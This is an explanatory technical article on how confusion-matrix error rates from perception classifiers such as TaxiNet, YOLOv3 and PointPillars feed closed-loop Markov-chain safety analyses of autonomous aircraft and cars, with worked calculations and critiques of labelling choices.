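# Using a Classifier's Confusion Matrix in System-Level Safety Analysis

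## What a confusion matrix records and what a safety analysis needs

A confusion matrix is a table of test results for a classifier, a program that assigns each input (such as a camera image) to one of a fixed set of classes. Testers run the classifier on items whose true classes they know and count, for each true class, how often the classifier reported each possible class. The diagonal cells count correct reports, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. Machine-learning engineers routinely use these tables to judge a classifier or compare two of them. Since 2021, researchers in control engineering and formal verification (the proof or computation of a system's properties from a mathematical model of it) have also used the counts to estimate how likely a whole machine is to break a safety requirement. The machine is a car, an aircraft or a robot that acts on the classifier's reports.

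The counts don't give that estimate directly, because a classifier is tested on separate items, while a safety requirement concerns a sequence of actions by a whole system. In the test, each image counts once, the order of the images doesn't matter, and a wrong answer has no physical effect. In use, a car might be required to stop before a crosswalk when a pedestrian is waiting there. Whether it does depends on many successive images, the car's speed and brakes, and how the control software responds to each classification. A single misclassification may be harmless when the car is far from the crosswalk but fatal when it is close.

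Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, attribute the gap between classifier evaluation and safety analysis to a division of labour. Engineers who build a car's perception system evaluate it with standard classification metrics. Those who build the controller can prove that it meets its requirements, but they assume that the perception system's output is correct. Both teams can therefore do their jobs well without anyone knowing how likely the car is to behave safely with its error-prone classifier.

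Nobody knows how to state, in terms of pixels, what makes an image show a pedestrian, so we cannot write a formal requirement for recognising pedestrians and prove that the neural network meets it. A requirement for the car, such as "keep 5 metres from obstacles", is easy to state. Proof methods for neural networks exist, but they mostly check whether small changes to an input alter the output, and Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, point out that such checks cannot establish properties of the system. A confusion matrix can be used without defining what a pedestrian looks like. It summarises how often the classifier goes wrong and in which direction, and an analyst can combine it with a model of the rest of the system.

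### Counts and rates: the TaxiNet example

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a neural network named TaxiNet estimates two quantities from the picture: the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and its heading error, the angle in degrees between the aircraft and the line. A controller then steers. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed the safety of this arrangement. TaxiNet's outputs are continuous numbers, so they sorted them into bins and treated the network as a classifier. For the heading they used three classes: no angle, a negative angle (the aircraft points left of the line) and a positive angle (it points right). Boeing supplied 11,108 test images, with these results:

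| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

To turn the counts into rates, divide each count by the total of its row. If C[k, j] is the number of images of true class k that the network reported as class j, the estimated probability of report j given true class k is

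α(k, j) = C[k, j] / (C[k, 1] + C[k, 2] + … + C[k, K]),

where K is the number of classes. For a straight heading reported as straight this gives 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. The whole table becomes:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.000 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

Each off-diagonal entry is an error rate: the share of test items of one true class that the classifier reported as a particular wrong class. The rows differ a great deal. TaxiNet reported the right class for 70% of all the images, but for 96% of the left headings and only 52% of the right ones. It never reported a left heading as right, and yet it reported 211 right headings as left. (The zero is a count from 2,101 images. It does not show that the mistake is impossible.)

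Not every paper lays the table out this way. Păsăreanu and colleagues put the true class in the rows, whereas Badithela and colleagues put it in the columns, as does *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's later doctoral thesis. The word "actual" does not always mark the true class either. It does in the body of the TaxiNet paper, but in the appendix a column headed "Actual Label" holds the network's reports. Confusing rows with columns is easy to do and hard to notice afterwards. Dividing the TaxiNet counts by column totals gives 0.49, 0.46 and 0.05 for the reports of "left", which sum to one just as a correct row does. But these are the chances of each true heading given the report, and the analysis needs the chance of each report given the true heading. The reliable check is to compare the row and column totals with the known number of test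 items in each true class.

### Why precision is the wrong input

Four summary figures recur in this literature, each defined relative to one class of interest. Recall is the share of items in that class that the classifier reports as that class. The miss rate is one minus the recall, and it matters most when the class is a hazardous one, such as pedestrians. The false-alarm rate is the share of items outside the class that the classifier reports as the class. Precision is the share of items reported as the class that actually belong to it.

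For left headings in the TaxiNet test, the recall is 2,010 / 2,101, or 95.7%, and the miss rate is 4.3%. The false-alarm rate is (2,139 + 211) / (7,035 + 1,972), or 26.1%. The precision is 2,010 / (2,139 + 2,010 + 211), or 46.1%, so more than half of the "left" reports were wrong.

Suppose the network behaves the same on each true heading and only the prevalence changes, that is, how common each heading is. An aircraft that taxis well points straight ahead nearly all the time, so suppose 9,600 of 10,000 images show a straight heading, 200 a left one and 200 a right one. At the rates above, the network reports "left" for about 191 of the left headings, 2,919 of the straight ones and 21 of the right ones. Only 191 of these roughly 3,131 reports are correct, so the precision for "left" drops from 46% to 6%. The table compares this case with the test images and with an equal mix of headings.

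| Mix of true headings (straight / left / right) | Recall, left | Miss rate, left | False-alarm rate, left | Precision, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images: 63% / 19% / 18% | 95.7% | 4.3% | 26.1% | 46.1% |
| Equal thirds | 95.7% | 4.3% | 20.6% | 69.9% |
| Mostly straight: 96% / 2% / 2% | 95.7% | 4.3% | 30.0% | 6.1% |

Recall and the miss rate do not change with prevalence. The false-alarm rate changes a little because it pools straight and right headings, which the network mistakes for left at different rates (0.304 and 0.107), so it depends on their proportions. With only two classes, it would be a property of the classifier alone. The separate entries of each row need not change with prevalence, but they do change if the images within a class change, for instance if the test images show dry taxiways and the aircraft operates in rain.

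Another, more practical reason to work with the row entries is that the machine's own behaviour determines how often each true class comes up in operation. The better the controller steers, the rarer left headings are. The safety analysis therefore has to work out how often they occur, and an analyst who used the precision measured on the test images would instead be assuming the mix of headings in those images.

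Published precision values also need checking, because papers may define precision differently. Badithela and colleagues define it as the true-positive rate divided by the sum of the true-positive and false-positive rates. This matches the ordinary definition only when the class makes up half of the test items. On the TaxiNet counts, their formula would give 79% for left headings, compared with 46% under the ordinary definition.

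### The classifier inside a closed loop

The controller steers the aircraft based on TaxiNet's report, and the next photograph shows the taxiway from the aircraft's new position. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop because the classifier's report affects its next input.

Because of the loop, two errors with similar-looking rates can have very different consequences. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, suppose that the aircraft points right and the network correctly places it on the centre line. If the network classifies the heading as straight, as it did for 744 of the 1,972 right-heading images, the controller carries straight on. The aircraft drifts to the right, and later images give the system a chance to correct the drift. If the network classifies the heading as left, as it did for 211 of the images, the controller turns the aircraft further right. The model counts that as an immediate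 failure because the turn takes the aircraft past the permitted angle. The confusion matrix alone does not show that the rarer error is more dangerous.

Before computing anything, the analyst needs a safety property, a precise statement of what the whole system must always or never do. Boeing supplied two. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, which would put it off the taxiway, and its heading must never be more than 35 degrees from the line, because it would then be difficult to manoeuvre. Neither failure is a class in the confusion matrix. TaxiNet never reports "off the taxiway", but a series of ordinary misclassifications made while the aircraft is still on the taxiway can lead it off.

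Analysts write such properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The first TaxiNet property gives rise to the formula

P=? [ F (cte = −1) ].

Here *cte* ("cross-track error") is the aircraft's position relative to the centre line, and the model sets it to −1 when the aircraft has left the taxiway. F means "eventually", at some step from now on, and P=? denotes the probability to be computed. The whole formula means "What is the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway?" In the TaxiNet model a run ends after a set number of steps, so "eventually" means "before the run ends", and a probability of failure means little without the length of the run.

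The model is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the present state. In the TaxiNet chain, a state includes the aircraft's true position and heading, the network's latest reports and the controller's chosen action. The rows of the rate table directly give the probabilities of the network's next reports. For example, when the true heading is straight, the next heading report is "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. In this model, the controller and the aircraft's movement follow fixed rules, so all the randomness comes from the classifier.

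A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, takes the chain and the formula and computes the probability from the chain's transition probabilities, without simulating journeys and counting failures. The part of the model that represents the camera and the network grows with the number of classes, not the size of the network, and the analyst needs to see only the network's outputs.

The same miss rate can imply an alarming or a negligible probability of failure, depending on the property and on how the errors cluster. With the 4.3% miss rate for left headings, suppose the camera takes ten successive images of an aircraft that points left. If a single miss breaks the property, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.957¹⁰, about 36%. If the property breaks only when the network misses all ten times, the probability is 0.043¹⁰, or roughly 2 in 100 trillion. Both calculations assume that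 the misses are independent. If a lasting cause such as glare on the lens instead spoils either all ten images or none, both probabilities are 4.3%.

Safety also depends on the rest of the system. Badithela and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian and varied its top speed while keeping the confusion matrix fixed. The car was generally less likely to stop where it should when its top speed was higher, because a faster car has fewer steps to recover from a misclassification.

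### Where the method came from

Roboticists were computing probabilities of this kind before anyone took the error rates from a confusion matrix. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error*, Johnson and Kress-Gazit (2011) dropped the usual assumption of perfect sensing and calculated the probability that a robot's controller would satisfy a set of temporal-logic requirements. As *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* notes, their algorithms took the sensor's error model as given. That may be reasonable for a simple sensor, since someone can measure or specify how it fails, but for a neural network that processes street scenes, obtaining the error model is the hard part.

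In 2021, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray derived an error model from the confusion matrix. They used it to build a Markov chain and proved that the chain gives the same probability of the system meeting its requirement as their direct definition does. They assumed a static scene and a controller that treats each classifier report as true.

In *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) extended the method from analysis to design. Their procedure, DeepDECS, searches for controllers that meet the system's requirements despite the classifier's known errors. They tested it in simulation on a mobile robot that must avoid collisions and a car that must keep its driver attentive. An overlapping group of researchers published the TaxiNet study in 2023.

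*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to surroundings that change during operation, and it still evaluates the network by its confusion matrix. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also computes its perception probabilities from a confusion matrix, measured on a representative dataset from simulation or the real world.

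*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) objects that scenario-based verification often fails to provide guarantees that hold for a finite number of test items. This criticism partly applies to the founding work too. Badithela and colleagues treated the measured rates as the true ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals, which allow for the limited number of test images, but could not analyze runs longer than four steps within a two-hour limit.

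A failure probability computed with this method is sound only under four assumptions. The labels must be relevant, so that the classes in the matrix separate errors that change what the machine does from those that do not. Every row must contain enough data, because a rate estimated from a few hundred items can differ considerably from the true rate. Errors must be independent given the true state, so that an error at one moment does not change the probability of an error at the next. The test data must be representative, drawn from the same distribution of conditions that the machine will meet in operation.

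## Choosing which errors to count

Which labels are relevant in a confusion matrix depends on what the controller does with each report. Suppose four pedestrians wait at a crosswalk and the car stops as soon as its software reports one of them. If the software finds one and misses three, the car still stops, just as it would with perfect perception. An ordinary confusion matrix records three misses, so an analysis that uses those counts overstates the danger. Labels can also understate the danger. If the software finds a pedestrian behind the car but misses one in front, a matrix that records only whether it found "a pedestrian nearby" counts a success.

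These examples involve an object detector, which has a harder task than TaxiNet because it must locate each object in an image with a box as well as classify it. When it fails, it usually outputs nothing, so the matrix needs an extra class for "nothing there".

### Labels by object and labels by proposition

*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) compares two ways of labelling the confusion matrix. Its modelled car must stop just before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. It sorts everything on the road into pedestrians and obstacles (such as vehicles and cones), and adds a third class called "empty".

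With class labels, the analyst counts every object that human annotators marked in the test images, using "empty" if the detector reported nothing, and computes the rates α as for TaxiNet. For a scene with several objects, Badithela and colleagues multiply the rates:

P(reports y₁, …, yₘ given objects x₁, …, xₘ) = α(x₁, y₁) × … × α(xₘ, yₘ).

If a detector has a 64% chance of finding each of two pedestrians, and its misses are independent, it has a 41% chance of finding both and a 13% chance of finding neither. For a car that stops for either pedestrian, finding at least one is enough for a correct report, and the chance of that is 87%. But if the same parked van hides both people, the misses are not independent, and the chance of missing both is closer to 36% than to 13%.

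Proposition labels avoid this multiplication because they count a group as a unit, so a crowd of ten pedestrians counts once. A proposition is a statement that is true or false of the scene, such as "there is a pedestrian". With a second proposition, "there is an obstacle", every scene falls under one of four labels: neither, pedestrian only, obstacle only, or both. For each image, the analyst works out which label is true and which label the detector's reports imply, then adds one to the confusion matrix cell for that pair.

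The first test, which used a camera-based detector named YOLOv3, shows the difference. Within 10 metres of the car, the detector found 31 of 158 individual pedestrians, or 20%. It reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 107 images that had at least one in that range, or 25%.

A wrong label does not always mean a wrong action. Of those images, 22 contained both a pedestrian and an obstacle, and YOLOv3 never reported both. It reported only a pedestrian in 5 images, only an obstacle in 4, and nothing in 13. All 22 labels were wrong, but a car that stops for any pedestrian would have acted correctly in the 5 images where YOLOv3 reported one. When adding the matrix to the system model, the analyst therefore sums the rates of all reports that lead to the same action.

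The propositions should come from the planner, the software that chooses the car's manoeuvres. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) points out that a planner that treats bicycles differently from cars needs a proposition for bicycles. Each added proposition quadruples the number of cells in the matrix, because n propositions give 2ⁿ labels and 4ⁿ cells. Two propositions need 16 cells and five need 1,024, most of which would hold few counts or none.

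### Separate matrices by distance

A detector generally does better on near objects than on far ones, and the car's last chance to brake comes when the pedestrian is near. A single matrix averages over all distances, so it assigns the same error rate to a pedestrian 5 metres away and one 45 metres away. Badithela and colleagues instead sorted the objects into bands 10 metres deep and built one matrix for each band. As the modelled car approaches the crosswalk, the analysis moves from one matrix to the next. (Analysts can split matrices by weather or lighting in the same way.)

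The experiments used both kinds of label, with and without the split by distance, on the first 85 scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings in which annotators marked objects twice a second. Each scene is 20 seconds long. The computed probability that the car would meet its requirement was only about 20%, and the published version gives that figure for a maximum speed of 1 in the model's units. Splitting by distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds. Proposition labels also raised it.

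The 20% rate doesn't measure how safe self-driving cars are in general. YOLOv3 was trained on a different set of images and used one camera and no other sensor, and the analysis left out tracking, which lets a car keep account of a pedestrian whom the detector misses in the next image. The number of pedestrians is also small for a safety estimate. The published version gives 31 of 152 pedestrians instead of 31 of 158, which hardly changes the rate.

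The second test, in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, the 2024 thesis chapter, used far more data and a stronger detector. PointPillars works on lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances all around the car, and the test covered 6,019 scans from nuScenes. The counts in the chapter give these recalls:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Detected as pedestrians | Recall, pedestrians | Recall, obstacles |
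|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 2,907 | 1,849 | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 8,222 | 5,443 | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 6,887 | 4,290 | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 5,484 | 3,302 | 60% | 69% |

Splitting by distance makes little difference for pedestrians here. Their pooled recall is 63%, and the recall in every distance band is within three or four points of that. But recall for obstacles falls from 90% to 69% over the same range. The usefulness of the split therefore depends on the detector and the class, and an analyst can check this by computing the rates before building any larger model.

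The chapter's matrix for 41 to 50 metres contains no pedestrians, detected or missed, so the detection rate at that distance is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If software replaces it with zero, the analysis would treat the classifier as never detecting pedestrians at that distance, and using the pooled rate instead would be a guess.

### Grouping by patches of road

Proposition labels can hide missed objects, and this problem grows with the sensor's field of view. A lidar covers every direction, so "there is a pedestrian between 1 and 10 metres away" may refer to someone on the pavement behind the car. If another person stands in the car's path and the detector finds only the one behind, the matrix still records a correct report.

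The thesis chapter therefore divides each distance band into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car. It checks the propositions in each patch separately, so a detection behind the car cannot make up for a miss in front. At a radius of 10 metres, each patch spans about 14 degrees, so about 25 of them surround the car.

For each band, the next table shows how often PointPillars reported the right label when the true label was "pedestrian only", and its recall for individual pedestrians.

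| Distance | Individual pedestrians | "Pedestrian only", whole band | "Pedestrian only", by patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 72% | 65% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 74% | 65% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 65% | 62% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 60% | 59% |

Within 10 metres, with the same detector and scans, 373 of 520 labels (72%) are correct for whole bands, compared with 649 of 1,004 (65%) for patches. The whole-band figure is higher because detecting any one of several pedestrians in a band is enough to make its label correct. The difference is larger if we include scenes that also contain an obstacle. With those scenes included, PointPillars reported a pedestrian at 11 to 20 metres in 78% of the bands that contained one, but in only 65% of the patches that did.

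The system results follow the same order. For a car approaching a pedestrian, ungrouped propositions gave the highest probability of meeting the requirement, followed by the patches and then class labels. Part of the whole-band labels' advantage is legitimate, since the car doesn't need to count the people in a crowd, but part comes from crediting detections that could not have helped. It would therefore be a mistake to prefer these labels just because they make the analysis "less conservative", as the earlier papers put it.

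Counting patches doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the matrix still pools patches in front of the car with those beside and behind it. If PointPillars does worse straight ahead than elsewhere, the 65% figure won't show it. For a car that only drives forward, it would be safer to count only the patches it could enter. The problem is smaller with a single forward-facing camera, and grouping by distance may then be enough, according to the thesis chapter.

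### The missing count of "nothing there"

Every row of TaxiNet's matrix has a definite total because every photograph has a true heading, but a detector's "nothing there" row has no definite total. When a detector correctly reports nothing in a photograph of an empty street, that could count as one correct answer, one for each patch of road, or one for each of the millions of places where it could have drawn a box.

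Engineers who only want to compare detectors don't need to count true negatives, the cases where the detector correctly reports nothing. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes the conventional measures as built from counts of correct detections, false detections and misses, which are all that precision and recall require. A safety analysis also needs true negatives if the requirement forbids stopping for no reason, because engineers must then know how often the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road.

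In the 2022 paper, Badithela and colleagues left out detections of objects that no annotator had marked, because they considered such objects irrelevant to the evaluation. As a result, their matrix for the first 10 metres shows 3,227 correct reports of "empty" and no false alarms. In a model built on this matrix, the car never brakes for a false alarm at that range. The analyst has therefore assumed, without measuring it, that this part of the requirement is met.

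The thesis chapter repeats the remark about ignoring these detections, but its tables do contain some. They lead to very different false-alarm rates:

| Matrix for the first 10 metres | Pedestrian reported, nothing there | All entries for "nothing there" | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, class labels | 0 | 3,227 | 0% |
| PointPillars, class labels | 369 | 6,533 | 5.6% |
| PointPillars, propositions, whole band | 54 | 74 | 73% |
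| PointPillars, propositions, by patch | 147 | 176 | 84% |

The last two rates are absurd because both proposition matrices have a zero where the correct reports of "nothing there" should be, so the only entries left are mistakes. Dividing by the total, as the method requires, then implies that the car detects nonexistent pedestrians most of the time.

We can estimate the missing number for whole bands, because each scan should add exactly one count to each band's matrix. The matrix for the first 10 metres holds 3,571 counts out of 6,019 scans, so presumably the other 2,448 scans had nothing in that range and produced no report. Adding them brings the false-alarm rate down from 73% to about 2%. If we instead counted each of 25 patches around the car separately, there would be roughly 145,000 empty patches and the rate would be about 0.1%. The first figure is a rate per scan and the second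 is a rate per patch, so neither is more correct.

The same arithmetic is a useful check on published tables. The first test had 85 scenes of 40 images each, or 3,400 images, but the proposition matrix in the 2022 version adds up to 3,872. In the 2023 version it adds up to 3,291, mostly because the number of correct "empty" reports dropped from 3,227 to 2,722.

To calculate a usable false-alarm rate, the analyst has to decide what counts as one opportunity for a false alarm, which also depends on the controller. If the car decides once per image whether to stop at the crosswalk, the rate is the fraction of images with a truly empty crosswalk in which the classifier reported a pedestrian on it. Someone must also check the unmatched detections by eye, because some will be real pedestrians whom the annotators missed.

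### Turning a continuous output into classes

TaxiNet estimates an angle, and the analysts chose where "straight" ends and "left" begins. That choice affects the error rates even though the network stays the same. Suppose the true headings are spread evenly over a bin of width w, and the network's estimate is always too high by an amount e, smaller than w. The estimate lands in the next bin whenever the true heading lies within e of the upper edge, which happens in a share e / w of cases. For an error of 2 degrees and a range from −35 to +35 degrees, equal bins give:

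| Bin width | Number of bins | Cells in the matrix | Share of estimates in the wrong bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3° | 3 | 9 | 9% |
| 10° | 7 | 49 | 20% |
| 5° | 14 | 196 | 40% |

Wide bins make the network look better than narrow ones do, and they hide large errors. With bins 23.3 degrees wide, an estimate can be off by more than 20 degrees and still count as correct. The model then treats an aircraft pointing 12 degrees off the line like one pointing 34 degrees off, though the second has almost reached the 35-degree limit. Narrow bins separate those cases, but they spread the same test images over more rows. Boeing's 11,108 images would give an average of about 3,700 per row with three bins and about 800 with fourteen.

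A low error rate is therefore no reason to choose a bin width. The sensible places for bin edges are the values at which the controller changes its action and those at which the safety property fails. A controller that steers in proportion to the angle has no such switching points, so any set of bins is an approximation. In that case, the analyst can repeat the calculation with narrower bins and check whether the system's failure probability, rather than the error rate, stabilizes. Badithela and colleagues skip this step and assume that someone has already reduced the car's continuous motion to a finite set of states.

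Detectors need a similar cutoff, which is easier to overlook. A detector's box never exactly matches the real object, so the analyst must decide how far off it can be and still count as a detection. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, allowed 2 metres between the centre of the box and the centre of the object. A box that is 2.1 metres off then counts as a miss, and its object may receive a high danger score, although they note that a real planner might handle the error without difficulty. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes measuring from the corners of the box instead of the centre, because the clearance a car needs depends on where an object's edges are.

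### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Relabelling sorts errors into those that change the car's action and those that do not. Other researchers give each error a size. Kaul and colleagues ask how hard the car would have to brake because of it. For a stationary object that the detector has missed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 (R − v t)),

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 10 metres per second, an object 50 metres ahead calls for about 1.1 m/s², which is gentle braking. At 10 metres it calls for 7.1 m/s², an emergency stop. Ordinary recall counts the two misses equally.

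The harm from a phantom is needless braking, measured as the average deceleration multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. One phantom in nuScenes stayed in view for 19 seconds. The braking it would have required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the total came to 7.2 m/s of lost speed. Duration can also reverse a ranking. Of two lidar systems, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and accounted for 1.5 times as much lost speed in total.

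Across three systems and two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. This suggests that raw counts exaggerate the danger, although the size of the effect depends on the thresholds. Some of the remaining errors are not dangerous either, because the first filter checks only whether a collision is physically possible and does not account for lanes. About 90% of the "critical" missed cars in nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, not to certify safety.

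*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that such weighting tracks safety. Its score penalises a predicted box that fails to cover the object as seen from the car, or that places it farther away than it is, since both errors can lead the planner to drive too close. In closed-loop simulation, the strength of correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual summary of a detector's accuracy, 0.806 for nuScenes' own score, and 0.925 for nuScenes' score combined with the new penalties. *EPSM* (2025), which rates the detection of objects and lanes together, found that ordinary and safety-based scores agreed in most scenarios, but also found cases where the ordinary scores were good and the perception was still unsafe.

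The analyst can use these scores to decide which errors need their own rows and columns in the matrix. The scores cannot replace the matrix, because a Markov chain needs the probability of each report, which a severity score does not provide.

A more direct way to find out is to test the planner itself. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add an imaginary object to the scene and see whether the planner's action changes. They do this to save computing time by examining only the parts of an image that matter, but the same test can also show which misses a matrix should count. They apply it to a braking controller that chooses among keeping speed, slowing down and braking hard. The controller works out how much braking each object in the scene requires and acts on the largest amount. A missed object therefore matters only if it requires a stronger action than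 the current one. If two objects each require hard braking, missing one of them does not change the action, but missing both does.

For such a controller, "there is a pedestrian who requires hard braking" is a sound label, and the number of pedestrians is irrelevant. That changes if the planner adds together the braking each pedestrian requires, for instance by slowing down more for a crowd than for one person. Several people who would not affect the action individually can then change it together, and an analyst who checks only whether the detector found somebody would miss the error.

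## Building the closed-loop model and computing the probability of failure

Some systems act on a single classification, and their failure rate takes one multiplication. Suppose a camera looks into a factory press before each stroke, and a classifier reports whether a worker's hand is inside. If it reports "clear", the press comes down unless a backup device, a curtain of light beams across the opening, detects the hand and stops it. An accident needs a hand in the press, a miss by the classifier and a failure of the curtain, so

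accidents per year = (times per year a hand is in the press) × (miss rate) × (chance that the curtain also fails).

Suppose the press makes a million strokes a year and a hand is inside at one stroke in 10,000, or 100 times a year. With a miss rate of 10% and a curtain that fails one time in 100, there are 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year, or one every ten years on average.

Safety engineers draw this reasoning as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that cause it. Where several failures must all occur, their probabilities multiply. The confusion matrix supplies only the miss rate. The frequency of the hazard has to come from watching the factory, and data on the curtain has to supply the chance that it fails when the classifier has already missed the hand. That chance may be much higher than the curtain's average failure rate. If oil mist affects both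 devices, the curtain might fail in 20 of every 100 cases where the classifier misses the hand, which would raise the expected number of accidents to two a year.

False alarms need a separate calculation. Nearly every stroke could trigger one, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would stop the press needlessly about 10,000 times a year.

### When the classifier gets several looks

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at speed 2, in arbitrary units, and its classifier runs four times. Each "pedestrian" report lowers the speed by one, and each "clear" report raises it by one, up to a maximum of 2. Once the car stops, it stays stopped. The system fails if the car is still moving after the fourth report. On each run, the classifier misses the pedestrian with probability m, and we assume for now that the misses are independent.

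Whether the car stops depends on the order of the misses as well as their number. If the classifier detects the pedestrian twice and then misses twice, the car has stopped by the second look, so the misses do no harm. If the same detections and misses alternate, starting with a detection, the car slows down and speeds up twice and never stops. An ordinary fault tree cannot distinguish these cases because it shows which failures must occur together but not in what order.

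The car's past affects its future only through its present speed, so we can model it as a Markov chain with three states (speed 2, speed 1 and stopped), however many looks there are. We could instead list every sequence of reports and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. That is easy for four looks, which give 16 sequences, but 30 looks give more than a billion.

This depends on the controller, which here responds only to the latest report and the current speed. If it waited for two "pedestrian" reports in a row before braking, the state would also have to include the previous report. The chain would have up to twice as many states, but the method would be the same.

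### The 2021 algorithm

Badithela and colleagues gave the general procedure for building such a chain from a list of system states, a controller, a confusion matrix and the true class of the object ahead. The true class stays fixed.

1. Set the probability of every transition between states to zero.
2. Choose a state and one of the reports that the classifier could give. Look up the state to which the controller would take the system in response.
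3. Find the probability of that report, given the true class, in the confusion matrix. Add it to the probability of the transition between the two states.
4. Do the same for every other report and every other state.

If K(s, y) is the state that follows s when the controller receives report y, and x is the true class, the finished chain has the transition probabilities

P(s, s′) = the sum of α(x, y) over all reports y for which K(s, y) = s′.

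For the four-look car this gives:

| Present speed | Next speed 2 | Next speed 1 | Stopped next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | m | 1 − m | 0 |
| 1 | m | 0 | 1 − m |
| Stopped | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why step 3 adds probabilities instead of writing them in. A stopped car stays stopped whichever report it receives, so the algorithm puts m and 1 − m into the same cell, where they sum to one. The algorithm likewise merges any two reports that lead to the same action from a given state. Two reports can therefore be equivalent in one state and different in another, and a relabelled confusion matrix cannot represent this.

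The work is proportional to the number of states times the number of classes. If the controller sometimes chooses at random, the analyst only has to divide each report's probability among the possible next states.

The algorithm produces a separate chain for each true class. To get one figure for the whole system, the analyst computes the failure probability for each class and weights it by how common that class is in operation. Prevalence enters only at this last step, so the analyst can change it without repeating the rest of the calculation.

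### What the equivalence proof establishes

In their 2021 paper, Badithela and colleagues define the probability of meeting a requirement independently of the algorithm. A run of the system is a sequence of states, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The probability of each step is the sum of the rates of all reports that would cause it. The probability of meeting the requirement is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that meet it. Badithela and colleagues then prove that the chain gives the same answer, so an analyst can run an existing model checker on the chain.

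The proof is short because the algorithm sets each transition probability to the sum given in the definition, so the chain and the definition assign the same probability to every run. The only substantial assumption is that classification errors are the sole source of randomness. If the brakes respond unpredictably on a wet road, the chain leaves out part of the risk, and the analyst must add the possible braking outcomes and their probabilities.

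The proof rules out a mistake in translating the definition into a chain. It is not evidence that a real car will fail as often as the model predicts, because the definition assumes independent errors when it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps.

### The four-look example worked through

The car starts at speed 2. The next table gives the probability of each speed after each look, first as a formula and then for a miss rate of 10%.

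| After look | Speed 2 | Speed 1 | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m = 10% | 1 − m = 90% | 0 |
| 2 | m = 10% | m(1 − m) = 9% | (1 − m)² = 81% |
| 3 | m²(2 − m) = 1.9% | m(1 − m) = 9% | (1 − m)²(1 + m) = 89.1% |
| 4 | m²(1 + m − m²) = 1.09% | m²(1 − m)(2 − m) = 1.71% | 1 − 3m² + 2m³ = 97.2% |

Each row is calculated from the one above. After the second look, for example, the car is at speed 2 with probability 10% and at speed 1 with probability 9%. A miss at the third look puts the car at speed 2 from either speed, so the new probability of speed 2 is 0.1 × (10% + 9%) = 1.9%. A detection slows the car from speed 2 to speed 1, so the new probability of speed 1 is 0.9 × 10% = 9%. A detection at speed 1 stops the car, which adds 0.9 × 9% = 8.1% to the 81% probability that it had already stopped, for a total of 89.1%.

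After the fourth look the car is still moving with probability 1.09% + 1.71% = 2.8%. In general,

probability of failure = 3m² − 2m³.

A direct count confirms the formula. The car stops as soon as the classifier detects the pedestrian twice in a row. Of the 16 possible sequences, eight never contain two consecutive detections: one with four misses, four with three misses, and three with two misses. Their probabilities add up to m⁴ + 4m³(1 − m) + 3m²(1 − m)², which simplifies to 3m² − 2m³.

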